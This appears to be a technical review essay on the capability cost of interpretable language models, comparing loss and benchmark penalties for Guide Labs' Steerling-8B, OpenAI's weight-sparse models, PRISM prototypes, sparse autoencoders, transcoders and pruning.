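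The penalty from the extra arithmetic therefore shrinks with scale and is nearly negligible for large models. A developer would still want to know whether learning the concepts makes the rest of the network worse at predicting text. The fitted exponents don't show whether it does, because the two effects are mixed together in the small models.

The sweep also covers a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude Madsen and colleagues describe. The largest budget is only 17 times the smallest for the ordinary models and 31 times for the concept models. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest budget in the sweep, so any conclusion about whether the offset stays small at that scale is an extrapolation.

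The fitted floors don't help much. Attaching a concept module can't make text more predictable, so it shouldn't lower the floor, though it could raise it if there were something the constrained model could never learn. Yet in both pairs the estimated floor is about 0.7 nats lower with the module. The intervals are wide enough for the true floors to be equal, though barely so for the autoregressive pair. For diffusion models with concepts, the interval runs from a perplexity of about 1.1, where almost every token is predictable, to about 12.

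This uncertainty makes the penalty at 8 billion weights impossible to pin down. If ordinary diffusion models cannot get below 2.66 nats, the best estimate of their floor, then none could beat Steerling-8B by more than 0.06 nats. If the floor is 1.95, at the low end of the interval, the gap could be as large as 0.77. (Steerling-8B also trained on a different mixture of text, so even this comparison is rough.)

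For diffusion models, the loss also depends on how many tokens the tester hides. Madsen and colleagues tried four ways of estimating it on the same models. The results differed by up to a nat, and the fitted loss floor ranged from 1.9 to 3.4. Losses can still be compared within a pair, because both models are measured the same way, but a diffusion model's loss can't be compared with an autoregressive model's. Madsen and colleagues also mention a 2025 study by von Rütte and colleagues in which several types of diffusion model ranked differently by loss than on downstream tasks.

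Despite these problems, the concept module plausibly carries only a small penalty. The finished model can still compute anything an ordinary transformer can, and the module's extra arithmetic becomes trivial at scale. But the evidence doesn't establish that the remaining penalty is constant, or how large it is.

### How much interpretability a penalty pays for

A loss penalty is uninformative without some measure of the interpretability that came with it. Suppose someone added a concept module with random directions and meaningless labels to an ordinary trained model. The remainder would make up the difference, so the loss would not change, and the formula for the logits would still hold exactly. The loss penalty would be 1 (ignoring the extra arithmetic), but nobody would understand the model any better.

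For concept modules, one such measure is the share of the logits that comes from concepts rather than the remainder. In Steerling-8B it is 88%. This share includes the unlabelled concepts, which have no human description when training ends, and it covers only the last step of the computation. The layers that produce h, and so determine which concepts are active, are as hard to understand as in any other transformer. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim the whole model is understandable.

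Dropping the remainder would raise the share to 100%. Madsen and colleagues tried this on a model with 1.5 billion weights, and its loss was higher throughout training. Its accuracy levelled off at about 31% instead of 36% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings to a passage. Guessing would score 25%. They kept the remainder, partly because they didn't know how the damage would grow with scale.

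This is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim of a fixed tax, because the design that Ismail and colleagues described had no remainder. Compression may explain the discrepancy. To save memory, the later design builds all the unlabelled concepts from only 256 directions, in a model whose internal state has 2,304 dimensions. Without a remainder, anything outside those 256 directions must be expressed through labelled concepts or is lost. If the 2025 models did not compress the unlabelled concepts, those concepts could have carried most of the information that the remainder carries in the later design. In a separate test that kept the remainder, the uncompressed version sent about 90% of the prediction through concepts and the compressed version about 80%, with no visible difference in capability.

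Weight sparsity has no equivalent of the remainder, because the small circuits are part of the computation itself, from input to output. But the surviving weights are only partly understandable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested them one at a time. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A weight passed if this recovered at least 75% of its effect, and if restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. To count as robust, it had to pass reliably on average over ten new pieces of text.

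In OpenAI's weight-sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights passed the robust test. The fairest comparison uses a pair of models by Drori with the same architecture, one sparse and one dense, trained on simple stories. There, 9.6% of the nonzero weights passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one, so the sparse model did about six times as well. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored the rules on the same text they were written from, the figures were 21.4% and 13.2%, a ratio of only 1.6. How much interpretability the constraint achieves thus depends heavily on how strict the test is, and under the strict one at least 85% of the nonzero weights have no short explanation. (Drori's sparse model keeps a dense output layer, which Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe as giving a better trade-off than making everything sparse.)

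In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the softmax linear unit, a change to how neurons respond that lets strongly active ones suppress weaker ones. More neurons then each corresponded to a single recognisable concept, with no loss in language modelling performance. But the researchers suspected that the model still relied on many other features spread across several neurons, and that these had become harder to study than in an ordinary model. Someone who looked only at the single-concept neurons could wrongly conclude that they understood the whole model.

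These kinds of interpretability have no common scale, so there is no way to tell whether sending 88% of a prediction through concepts makes a model more interpretable than making its circuits 16 times smaller. The measures also respond differently to longer training. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger models detect and separate concepts better, and that more training text brings the learned concepts closer to the meaning of their labels. In OpenAI's models, more training text generally made the circuits larger. The ratio between the two loss penalties therefore doesn't show that concept modules are a more efficient way to make models interpretable.

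OpenAI has also explored a way to avoid the penalty in deployed models. Gao and colleagues trained a weight-sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states, so that researchers could use the sparse model to explain the dense one. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other type. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. If bridges worked for large models, developers could study the sparse model and deploy the dense one without the penalty.

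### What loss alone leaves open

Both teams used loss to measure capability, so their measurements of the penalty could not show whether constrained and ordinary models with the same loss perform differently.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI compared sparse and dense models with equal pretraining loss, but they used their 20 tasks to measure circuit size. They pruned each model until it only just reached a fixed loss on the task, usually 0.15 nats (a probability of about 86% for the right answer), and then compared the sizes of the remaining circuits. Since the target loss was the same for every model, the circuit sizes don't show which model was better at the task. Scoring the complete models on the same tasks would have given a first estimate of a task penalty.

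An estimate of the penalty on tasks would have covered only very easy ones, because the weight-sparse models are too weak for harder ones. Gao and colleagues would like to build weight-sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, so at the current penalty a weight-sparse equivalent would need 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Even that model would be too weak for long agentic tasks, so researchers still couldn't measure the penalty on them directly.

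The Guide Labs models are larger, and their design makes it feasible to train one that can attempt real benchmarks, as the company did with Steerling-8B. But the sweep measures average loss on filtered web text, which contains little mathematics or code, so a penalty confined to those would look like a small offset. Reporting the loss separately for mathematics and code would take almost no extra work and would reveal such a penalty.

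## Interpretable models measured on knowledge, mathematics and coding tests

Steerling-8B, the diffusion model that Guide Labs built around its concept module, is large enough to test on the benchmarks developers use to compare ordinary models. Madsen and colleagues report its scores after pretraining, after a second stage called mid-training, and after instruction fine-tuning. They also describe a long stretch of pretraining in which the loss stayed level while some scores fell.

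### Level loss, falling exam scores

Guide Labs pretrained Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens and ran five benchmarks after every 50 billion. The loss fell quickly during the first half of the run and then levelled off. Scores on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense, rose and stayed near their peaks. But scores on MMLU and on WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, peaked around the midpoint and then declined.

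The model's MMLU score fell by about a quarter from its peak to 29.8%, which implies a peak near 40%. Guessing scores 25%, so roughly two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing disappeared while its loss barely changed. Among the transformers that Du and colleagues trained, those with the same loss had similar scores, but this model had very different scores at two points in training where its loss was similar.

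Madsen and colleagues attribute the decline in MMLU and WinoGrande scores to how they hid tokens during training. A diffusion model learns by filling in hidden text, and Guide Labs raised the typical share of hidden tokens from 20% at the start of training to 80% at the end. Scores on both tests peaked shortly before that share passed 50%. To test this explanation, the team trained the final checkpoint for another 10 billion tokens in two separate runs, one that varied the hidden share evenly and one that kept it around 80%. MMLU recovered to 41.6% in the first run and fell to 28.0% in the second. GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, was slightly lower in the first run (32.8%) than in the second (35.5%), and the other five tests differed by less than a point.

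The averaging argument probably explains how this could happen without a rise in loss, but here the reported loss is averaged over masking levels, from almost no hidden tokens to almost all, as well as over tokens. A model answering an exam question is given the whole question, so its score depends on predictions from nearly complete text. Late in pretraining, Steerling-8B was trained mostly on text with large parts missing. It could have improved at that and got worse with nearly complete text, without changing the average. Guide Labs' smaller diffusion models suggest that the two are quite different skills. Their loss fell as compute to the power −0.120 with 10% of tokens hidden, and as compute to the power −0.013 with 90% hidden. Plotting the loss at each masking level throughout the run would test this explanation.

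An autoregressive model can't fail in this way, because it always predicts from all the earlier tokens. The episode still shows that average loss can fail to reflect a large change in a model's knowledge. It isn't evidence against the concept module, which was present in both of the 10-billion-token runs.

Guide Labs had also relied on loss when choosing the masking schedule. In a trial with 1.5 billion weights, gradually increasing the masking gave a very slightly lower loss than varying it evenly, and the team adopted it partly for that reason. MMLU scores would not have given them a reason to choose differently, because the two schedules were indistinguishable on MMLU in the same trial, even when the team measured the probability of the right answer instead of counting correct answers.

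### Mathematics, code and the recovery

At the end of pretraining, Steerling-8B scored 14.0% on GSM8K. It scored 4.9% on HumanEval and 0.4% on MBPP, which both test writing short Python programs. The five benchmarks that the team ran during training included none of these tests, so the team found the problem only after the run ended. Madsen and colleagues attribute the low scores to the training data, in which slightly over 100 billion of the 1.2 trillion tokens were mathematics or code.

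Their experiments support this well for mathematics. They continued training from the final checkpoint for 10 billion tokens on each of four text mixtures. A mixture that was half mathematics raised the GSM8K score from 14.0% to 44.1%.

The case is weaker for code. Training on 10 billion tokens of code alone raised the HumanEval score only from 4.9% to 6.1%, or from 8 to 10 of its 164 problems. The pretraining data had already included 91 billion tokens of code, several times the amount of dedicated mathematics, so something other than a shortage of code may have held the model back on programming. Possible causes include the masking schedule, diffusion itself and the concept module, whose labels cover things like topic and tone but not exact details such as a variable's name.

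The full mid-training run lasted 150 billion tokens. It used more mathematics and code, evenly varied masking, and a learning rate that fell to zero. Scores rose to 46.4% on MMLU, 44.4% on GSM8K, 8.5% on HumanEval and 11.0% on MBPP. The average over the seven tracked tests rose from 32.1% to 42.4%.

Guide Labs tightened the interpretability constraint at the same time. It allowed at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts to contribute to each prediction, removed the remainder three times as often during training, and gradually stopped substituting the correct concept labels for the model's own. Scores still rose by 10 points, so the constraint was probably not the main limit on the pretrained model's scores, although the better data could have hidden a moderate penalty.

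Guide Labs ran a matched comparison for one part of the recipe, four short training phases that let users push the model's output towards a chosen concept. It repeated a 10-billion-token run with and without these phases. With them, MMLU was 1.4 points higher, GSM8K was 1.6 points lower, and the other three tests moved by less than a point. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so sampling error alone could produce a difference of that size. Training the model to respond to steering therefore seems to do little harm to its test scores, but both runs included the concept module, so the comparison doesn't measure the module's effect.

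### Steerling-8B beside ordinary models

Madsen and colleagues compare the mid-trained model with six open models of similar size. The table shows the mean score of all six and individual scores for all but DeepSeek 7B and Google's Gemma 7B. MATH contains competition problems, and ARC-Challenge contains school science questions.

| Test (% correct) | Steerling-8B | LLaDA 8B | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Mean of six |
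|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 70.5 | 76.0 | 79.1 | 83.8 | 77.7 |
| WinoGrande | 64.2 | 74.8 | 72.5 | 77.3 | 77.2 | 74.1 |
| PIQA | 75.9 | 73.6 | 79.1 | 80.6 | 80.1 | 79.0 |
| MMLU | 46.4 | 65.9 | 45.9 | 65.4 | 63.7 | 58.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.3 | 45.9 | 46.3 | 53.1 | 79.8 | 54.4 |
| GSM8K | 44.4 | 70.3 | 13.1 | 48.7 | 67.5 | 43.9 |
| MATH | 8.0 | 31.4 | 4.3 | 16.0 | 19.1 | 16.9 |
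| Average | 51.6 | 61.8 | 48.2 | 60.0 | 67.3 | 57.8 |

LLaDA 8B is the closest comparison for Steerling-8B because both are diffusion models. The two tie on HellaSwag, and Steerling-8B scores higher on PIQA and ARC-Challenge. But it trails LLaDA 8B by 19.5 points on MMLU, 25.9 on GSM8K and 23.4 on MATH.

Madsen and colleagues say that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of its peers' average. The shortfall in the table is 11%, so the claim is roughly right, but it depends on which models and tests are included. Steerling-8B has a higher average than LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek 7B, which are older models, but trails both if GSM8K is left out. The shortfall is 17% against the other four models and 23% against OLMo 2. The comparison also omits HumanEval and MBPP, on which Steerling-8B did very badly. Guide Labs, whose business is interpretable models, has a commercial interest in how this comparison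 looks.

The company argues that the peers had between 2 and 16 times as much training compute. Steerling-8B can't reasonably be expected to match LLaMA 3, which Meta trained on roughly 11 times as many tokens, but the lower end of the company's range looks too high. Madsen and colleagues themselves describe some of the peers' budgets as comparable. Meta trained LLaMA 2 7B on 2 trillion tokens, and LLaDA's developers trained it on 2.3 trillion. At six operations per weight per token, those models used about 1.1 and 1.5 times the 7.6 × 10²² operations that Steerling-8B used. Compute therefore explains little of the gap between Steerling-8B and LLaDA.

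The scores cannot be reliably corrected for the rest of the difference in compute. Mid-training increased the number of tokens by an eighth and raised Steerling-8B's average by 10 points, but under the power law for ordinary models, an eighth more compute lowers the loss by only 0.7%. Better data and masking evidently mattered far more than the extra compute, and the peers differ from Steerling-8B in both.

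Guide Labs then fine-tuned the model on instructions. The fine-tuned model scored 44.6% on MMLU, 17.4% on the harder MMLU-Pro, 50.5% on ARC-Challenge, 49.2% on GSM8K and 10.4% on MATH. On GPQA, which tests graduate-level science, it scored 29.5%, where guessing would get 25%. Its average of 33.6% was 26% below the mean of five fine-tuned peers, and this time DeepSeek 7B scored higher.

If an interpretability constraint left a model with less useful features, the damage should appear in post-training. On the four tests run both before and after fine-tuning, Steerling-8B's deficit against the same five peers grew from 5 points to 15. But against LLaDA, whose fine-tuning recipe Guide Labs largely followed, all of the widening comes from ARC-Challenge. LLaDA's score there rose from 45.9% to 88.5%, which suggests that its developers changed how they ran the test. On the other three tests, Steerling-8B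 gained 1.8 points on average and LLaDA gained 1.0. DeepSeek 7B's GSM8K score rose from 17.4% to 63.0%, but it had much more left to gain than Steerling-8B, which had already learned a good deal of mathematics in mid-training.

### Why the gap is not the module's task penalty

Guide Labs did not train an 8-billion-parameter model with the same data and training method as Steerling-8B but without the concept module. LLaDA was trained on different text, and each of its tokens can attend to the whole sequence, whereas Steerling-8B's tokens can attend to later tokens only within blocks of 64. The peer models' scores come from their developers' reports, which don't all use the same test settings.

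The task penalty calculated from these scores depends mostly on which model's training recipe is used as the baseline. LLaMA 2 had slightly more compute than Steerling-8B but a lower average score, which would imply a task penalty below 1. Comparing Steerling-8B with LLaDA or OLMo 2 would instead suggest a substantial penalty.

Training a twin without the module would have taken about 161,000 more chip-hours. Guide Labs' scaling study does include smaller models with and without the module, all trained on the same web text, but Madsen and colleagues compare these only by loss. Ismail and colleagues found earlier that average error on five multiple-choice benchmarks ran parallel with and without the module. That result comes closest to a measured task penalty for this design, but it doesn't cover mathematics or code.

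The remainder offers another partial comparison. As described earlier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without one did worse on both loss and HellaSwag. Yet the February release post, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that deleting the remainder from the finished 8-billion-parameter model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. If that holds generally, a good model without a remainder exists, and training from scratch simply failed to find it. Part of the penalty would then come from the difficulty of training under the constraint, and a better training method could reduce it. (The two models differ in size, so this is only suggestive.)

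### Matched pairs with prototypes

The cleanest evidence comes from a different design. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, a paper from Harvard and Guide Labs, describe PRISM, a transformer that explains each prediction by pointing to similar passages in its training data. PRISM learns several thousand prototypes, which are directions in its final internal state. During training, an extra term in the objective pulls each prototype towards the states that real passages produce. For every prediction, the model picks the few prototypes most similar to its current state and adds them up, and a remainder covers whatever they miss:

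z = Σ aᵢpᵢ + r

Here z is the final state, pᵢ is a prototype, aᵢ ≥ 0 measures how similar pᵢ is to z, and r is the remainder. As with the concept module, each term contributes separately to every token's score, and any harm to prediction must come from the extra training objectives or the added computation. The added computation is small, since PRISM trained at 97% of the speed of an ordinary model at 1.6 billion parameters.

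Ley and colleagues trained ordinary GPT-style models and PRISM models on the same 10 billion tokens with the same optimiser, then tested both on seven multiple-choice benchmarks of common sense, reading and school science. In the worst pair for PRISM, its average score was 2.35 points below the ordinary model's. That gap is about half of the 4.7 points that the ordinary models gained from becoming more than twelve times larger.

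They trained ordinary models at four sizes on one of the datasets, so loss penalties and task penalties can be compared directly. With the number of tokens fixed, compute is roughly proportional to model size. For each PRISM model, the calculation below finds the size of ordinary model with the same loss, interpolating between the measured sizes on a logarithmic scale. It then does the same for the test scores. No match is possible where the ordinary model would have to be smaller than the smallest one trained.

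| PRISM model | Extra loss (nats) | Change in seven-test average (points) | Loss penalty | Task penalty, HellaSwag | Task penalty, ARC-Easy | Task penalty, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M, FineWeb | 0.094 | −1.32 | – | – | – | – |
| 350M, FineWeb | 0.126 | −1.32 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 760M, FineWeb | 0.128 | −2.13 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 1.6B, FineWeb | 0.046 | +0.06 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
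| 1.6B, Nemotron | 0.144 | −2.35 | – | – | – | – |

The loss penalty predicts the task penalties fairly well. Most task penalties are within a factor of about 1.4 of it, and on HellaSwag, which has by far the most questions, the task penalty is slightly smaller each time. The task penalty exceeds the loss penalty most on the average score, where it is 3.7 against 2.6. This difference comes mostly from BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. The ordinary model scored 62% on BoolQ, about what a model would get by always answering yes, and the PRISM model scored 53%. Without BoolQ, the task penalty on the average score falls from 3.7 to 1.8.

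Sampling error on the seven-test average is about half a point, which at these sizes corresponds to a factor of roughly 1.3 in compute, so finer distinctions are impossible. The 1.6-billion-parameter FineWeb model is also a later and stronger version of PRISM, with twice as many prototypes, and it uses at most 32 of them at a time instead of 256, so its lower penalty isn't evidence that the penalty shrinks with scale.

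Ley and colleagues trained PRISM for longer on the Nemotron data, which includes code and scientific text. PRISM needed between 40 and 50 billion tokens to match the loss and average score that the ordinary model reached with 10 billion. Measured in training tokens, the penalty is therefore a factor of 4 to 5 on both measures.

These pairs are the best support so far for using loss to predict an interpretable model's task penalty, but they cover only small models and easy questions. Even the largest ordinary models answered about half the questions correctly on average, and several of the tests offer only two choices. In theory, a discrepancy between the loss penalty and the task penalty is also least likely on common-sense questions with short answers, because they resemble ordinary text and don't require a long chain of exact steps.

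### When the interpretable part does all the work

Steerling-8B and PRISM both make predictions partly from a component that isn't interpretable. Stricter designs use only the interpretable part. A pure concept bottleneck, for example, predicts only from its list of concepts, and Gao and colleagues note in their survey that this often hurts accuracy.

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, argue that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. They claim in the abstract that their language models match equivalent opaque ones. They tested this in a tiny experiment, training an ordinary model with 4.2 million parameters and four interpretable ones on simple children's stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens.

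The pure bottleneck had more than ten times the perplexity of the ordinary model, a loss gap of over 2.3 nats. Adding a remainder closed most of the gap. Barbiero and colleagues' design did best among the interpretable models, though it has 43% more parameters than the ordinary one. When they switched off its remainder, its perplexity rose to about that of the pure bottleneck, so the interpretable part was still a poor predictor and the remainder supplied most of the performance. They did not test these models on reasoning, mathematics or coding, so the result adds to the evidence on loss but does not measure the penalty on tasks.

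They also found that, with the unlabelled concepts set aside, Steerling-8B's predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 of the labelled ones. Restricting the model to 16 active concepts, which would make its predictions much easier to inspect, degraded its performance.

The penalty from a strict bottleneck can differ greatly between tasks that look alike. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues, 2026) studies natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one passage implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The system breaks both passages into simple facts such as "girl HasProperty young", using 28 permitted relations, and adds related facts, such as "girl IsA child", from a public database. A small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, then makes the decision from these facts without seeing the original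 text. The paper compares this system with the same model fine-tuned on the text itself.

| Test | Reads the text | Reads only the facts | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (image captions) | 91.6% | 89.7% | −1.9 |
| Adversarial, round 1 | 70.4% | 56.5% | −13.9 |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 57.2% | 46.2% | −11.0 |
| Adversarial, round 3 | 55.3% | 46.3% | −9.0 |

On the captions, the penalty is about as large as the normal variation between training runs. People wrote the adversarial questions to try to fool a strong model. On these questions, reading only the facts reduced the model's advantage over guessing (which would score 33%) by between 37% and 46%.

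The errors show why. The 28 relations can't distinguish "since 1953" from "in 1953", or express "taller than" or "at least three". Captions rarely depend on such details, but the adversarial questions often do. Adding 600,000 training examples raised the adversarial average by only 0.6 points, so more data of this kind would not solve the problem. Some of the penalty may come from mistakes in extracting the facts rather than from the format. Each adversarial result also comes from a single training run.

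This is only an analogy for interpretable language models, because the constraint applies to the input of a fine-tuned classifier and there is no pretraining loss to compare. But the mechanism is the one expected from the averaging argument. A restricted vocabulary drops small details that seldom matter, so accuracy falls when the answer depends on them. Mathematics and code contain many such details. When Boufouss and colleagues gave the model both the text and the facts, accuracy on captions rose to 92.1%, slightly higher than with the text alone. However, the facts then no longer determined the answer by themselves, which is the same compromise as keeping a remainder.

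There is even less evidence about other interpretable designs. Codebook models express internal states as combinations of entries from a learned list, but their developers have tested them only at small sizes on a few tasks, according to the survey. Models such as Monet and MoE-X divide their computation among many specialised experts, so people can see which experts handled an input. The survey's summary table rates the performance of such methods against black-box models with labels such as "moderate" or an upward arrow. Gao and colleagues present the table as a reference, not a full evaluation, and it can't be used to calculate a compute penalty.

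No matched pair with both a loss and a task score has been tested on mathematics, programming, long inputs or agentic tasks, or after reinforcement learning. Steerling-8B has mathematics and programming scores, but there is no matched model to compare it with. The PRISM models do come in matched pairs, but they are too small for most of these tests. One of those pairs was trained on Nemotron data, which includes code, so Ley and colleagues could compare the two models' loss on code alone, even though neither can write programs well.

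## Trained models simplified afterwards

Simplifying a finished model allows a cleaner comparison than is possible with Steerling-8B and its peers, because the original and simplified versions share their training data, size and training run. Any difference in their scores therefore comes from the simplification. Researchers have also simplified models strong enough to attempt competition mathematics, whereas the matched pairs trained from scratch were too weak for it.

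### Replacing internal states with sparse features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal state x as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. An encoder scores every feature and keeps only the k highest scores. A decoder then adds up those k features, weighted by their scores:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)),  x̂ = W_dec z + b

Training brings the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. To find out what x̂ misses, researchers run the language model, replace x with x̂ at one layer, and run the remaining layers on x̂.

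In the GPT-4 experiment described at the start, Gao and colleagues used an autoencoder of 16 million features, placed five sixths of the way through the network. A loss penalty of 10 is compatible with recovering 98.2% of the loss because of how the recovered share is defined:

share recovered = (L_deleted − L_replaced) / (L_deleted − L_original)

Deleting the state altogether makes L_deleted so high that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If deletion raised the loss by 10 nats, recovering 98.2% of that increase would still leave a gap of 0.18 nats. For a model with a loss of 2 nats, that gap corresponds to a penalty of about 4 under the power law without a floor.

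Another common measure, the share of the state's variance that the autoencoder explains, can be even more misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in some models a single direction holds up to 99.9% of the variance. An autoencoder that reproduces this direction gets a very high score whatever else it misses. Their autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

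A smaller experiment gives a second estimate of the penalty in terms of training. A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of a feed-forward layer (the block of neurons that follows attention) from the layer's input. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025), replacing one such layer of Pythia-160M with a transcoder raised the loss to that of a checkpoint trained on 25% of the data. This is roughly a fourfold penalty, but the losses of Pythia's checkpoints were too uneven for a precise figure.

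Both estimates use only loss. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) also reports benchmark scores for three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 with an autoencoder inserted at one layer. The last column shows scores after brief fine-tuning to make the model work with the autoencoder.

| Model and test (% correct) | Original | Autoencoder inserted | Inserted, model adapted |
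|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, MMLU | 49.3 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| 2B, HellaSwag | 55.0 | 50.9 | 52.1 |
| 9B, MMLU | 70.0 | 64.2 | 65.7 |
| 9B, HellaSwag | 61.2 | 58.3 | 59.6 |
| 27B, MMLU | 72.1 | 70.9 | 71.3 |
| 27B, HellaSwag | 65.3 | 61.0 | 62.7 |

The exam questions of MMLU suffered more than common sense in the two smaller models, and less in the largest. With the autoencoder inserted, the 27B model fell to the level of the original 9B model on HellaSwag but stayed slightly above it on MMLU. So the task penalties probably differ, but not in a consistent order. (Google trained the three sizes differently, which makes the smaller models only a rough yardstick.)

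These results come from replacing the state at a single layer. Following a whole computation through interpretable features would require replacing the state at many layers, and the damage grows quickly as more are replaced. In Llama-3.1-8B, the loss was 3.55 nats with three autoencoders and 7.83 nats with seven, at which point the model is useless.

Researchers can also remove connections between features. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer model with 2.9 million weights, rewritten as about 331 million direct connections between interpretable parts. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the loss by 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1 nats. After the 85% cut, about 50 million connections remained, 17 times the number of weights in the original model. The model is too small for task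 scores to mean much.

### Long reasoning with sparse features

Most studies of features in reasoning models avoid the performance loss that comes from relying on the features alone. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026), for example, adds the autoencoder's reconstruction error back in, so the model performs as before. Like the remainder in a concept module, this error term supplies what the features miss, so the model's scores don't measure how well the features would do alone.

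Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, come closest to measuring that cost on hard problems. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of it that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. In the reasoning model, they put back the old feed-forward layers and added a transcoder beside each one to supply the difference:

old layer(x) + transcoder(x) ≈ new layer(x)

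So every change reasoning training had made in those layers had to pass through sparse features. The rest of the network stayed as hard to interpret as before.

The resulting models wrote coherent answers thousands of tokens long and typically recovered 50 to 90% of the accuracy that reasoning training had added. Fine-tuning the original feed-forward layers without sparsity left a similar shortfall. Hu and colleagues therefore attribute most of the shortfall to their training data, which came from a different reasoning model, rather than to the sparse features.

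Sparsity did make the models more likely to get stuck repeating text. The next table shows how often this happened, along with the share of tokens on which each model's top choice differed from the reasoning model's. MATH-500 and AIME 2025 are sets of competition math problems, and AIME is much harder.

| Feed-forward layers | Different top choice | Repetitive answers, MATH-500 | Repetitive answers, AIME 2025 |
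|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model's own | 0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Old layers, fine-tuned without sparsity | 8.5% | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| Old layers, about 10 active features each | 9.2% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| Old layers, about 0.1 active features each | 13.6% | 3.6% | 26.7% |
| Old layers alone | 28.5% | 21.8% | 44.3% |

Disagreement on single tokens was about 50% higher for the sparser transcoder version than for the denser one. The sparser version's breakdown rate was almost the same on MATH-500 but more than four times as high on AIME. AIME answers were about three times as long (13,000 tokens against 4,000), which gave the model more chances to fail. If each version's risk per token were the same on both benchmarks, the MATH-500 rates would imply breakdowns on about 9% of AIME answers for the denser version and 11% for the sparser one. The actual rates were 6% and 27%, so length can account for the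 denser version's rate, but something else about the hard problems made the sparser version less stable.

Accuracy varied much less between the versions than the breakdown rates did. Hu and colleagues suspect that the models break down mostly on problems they would have got wrong anyway. If so, a test that counts only correct answers would miss the damage. The damage might still show up in longer tasks, where a model has to drop an approach that isn't working and try another.

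### Familiar data and new data

Researchers usually measure loss on text that resembles the training data, but a hard task may not resemble that data at all. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether simplified models still work when the data change. Friedman and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types, then simplified the second layer's attention, which compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. They kept only the directions in which queries and keys varied most across 1,000 training sequences.

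With as few as four of the 32 dimensions left, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns of nesting. On patterns that had not appeared in training, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfect. The discarded directions varied too little to matter on familiar data, but the original needed them for the new patterns.

The same thing happened in slightly larger models that predicted the next character of Java code. Simplifying an attention head changed more of the model's correct predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. The difference was largest for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier in the function, and smaller for keywords and spaces. In one model, simplifying a single head that seemed to copy earlier words cut agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and 61% in an unfamiliar language. Programming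 depends on exact details like these, which earlier arguments suggested a constraint would harm.

Simplification doesn't always hurt on new data. When Friedman and colleagues made each token attend only to its single best match, the bracket model did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training. That simplification suits the task and doesn't depend on a sample of training data. Their models were also tiny, and they simplified one component at a time.

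*Line of Sight* (2025) found a similar failure in a larger model, which answers questions about images. The autoencoders recovered a fairly high share of the loss, and replacing the states for image tokens with the autoencoders' reconstructions lowered accuracy only slightly. When the researchers replaced the states for all tokens, accuracy fell almost to chance and the model stopped giving coherent answers. They think the likely cause is that they trained the autoencoders mostly on image captions but tested them on harder multiple-choice questions.

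### Pruning and the meaning of a small rise in perplexity

There is much more evidence on compression, which reduces the memory or compute a model needs but doesn't make it easier to understand. Pruning sets some of a finished model's weights to zero, and quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Pruning is the closer analogy to interpretable models because it removes connections, although it usually leaves far more than OpenAI's weight-sparse models have.

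*Compressing LLMs* (Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues, 2023) argues that perplexity does not reflect most of the damage from pruning. The team pruned Vicuna, a family of chatbots built on Meta's LLaMA, and counted a pruned model as adequate if it kept at least 95% of the original's score. Perplexity did not change significantly until they had removed 45 to 60% of the weights. But with 30 to 35% removed, no pruning method produced a model that was adequate on factual questions. When the prompt included documents containing the answer, Vicuna-7B remained adequate with up to about 40% of the weights removed, and Vicuna-13B with up to about 50%.

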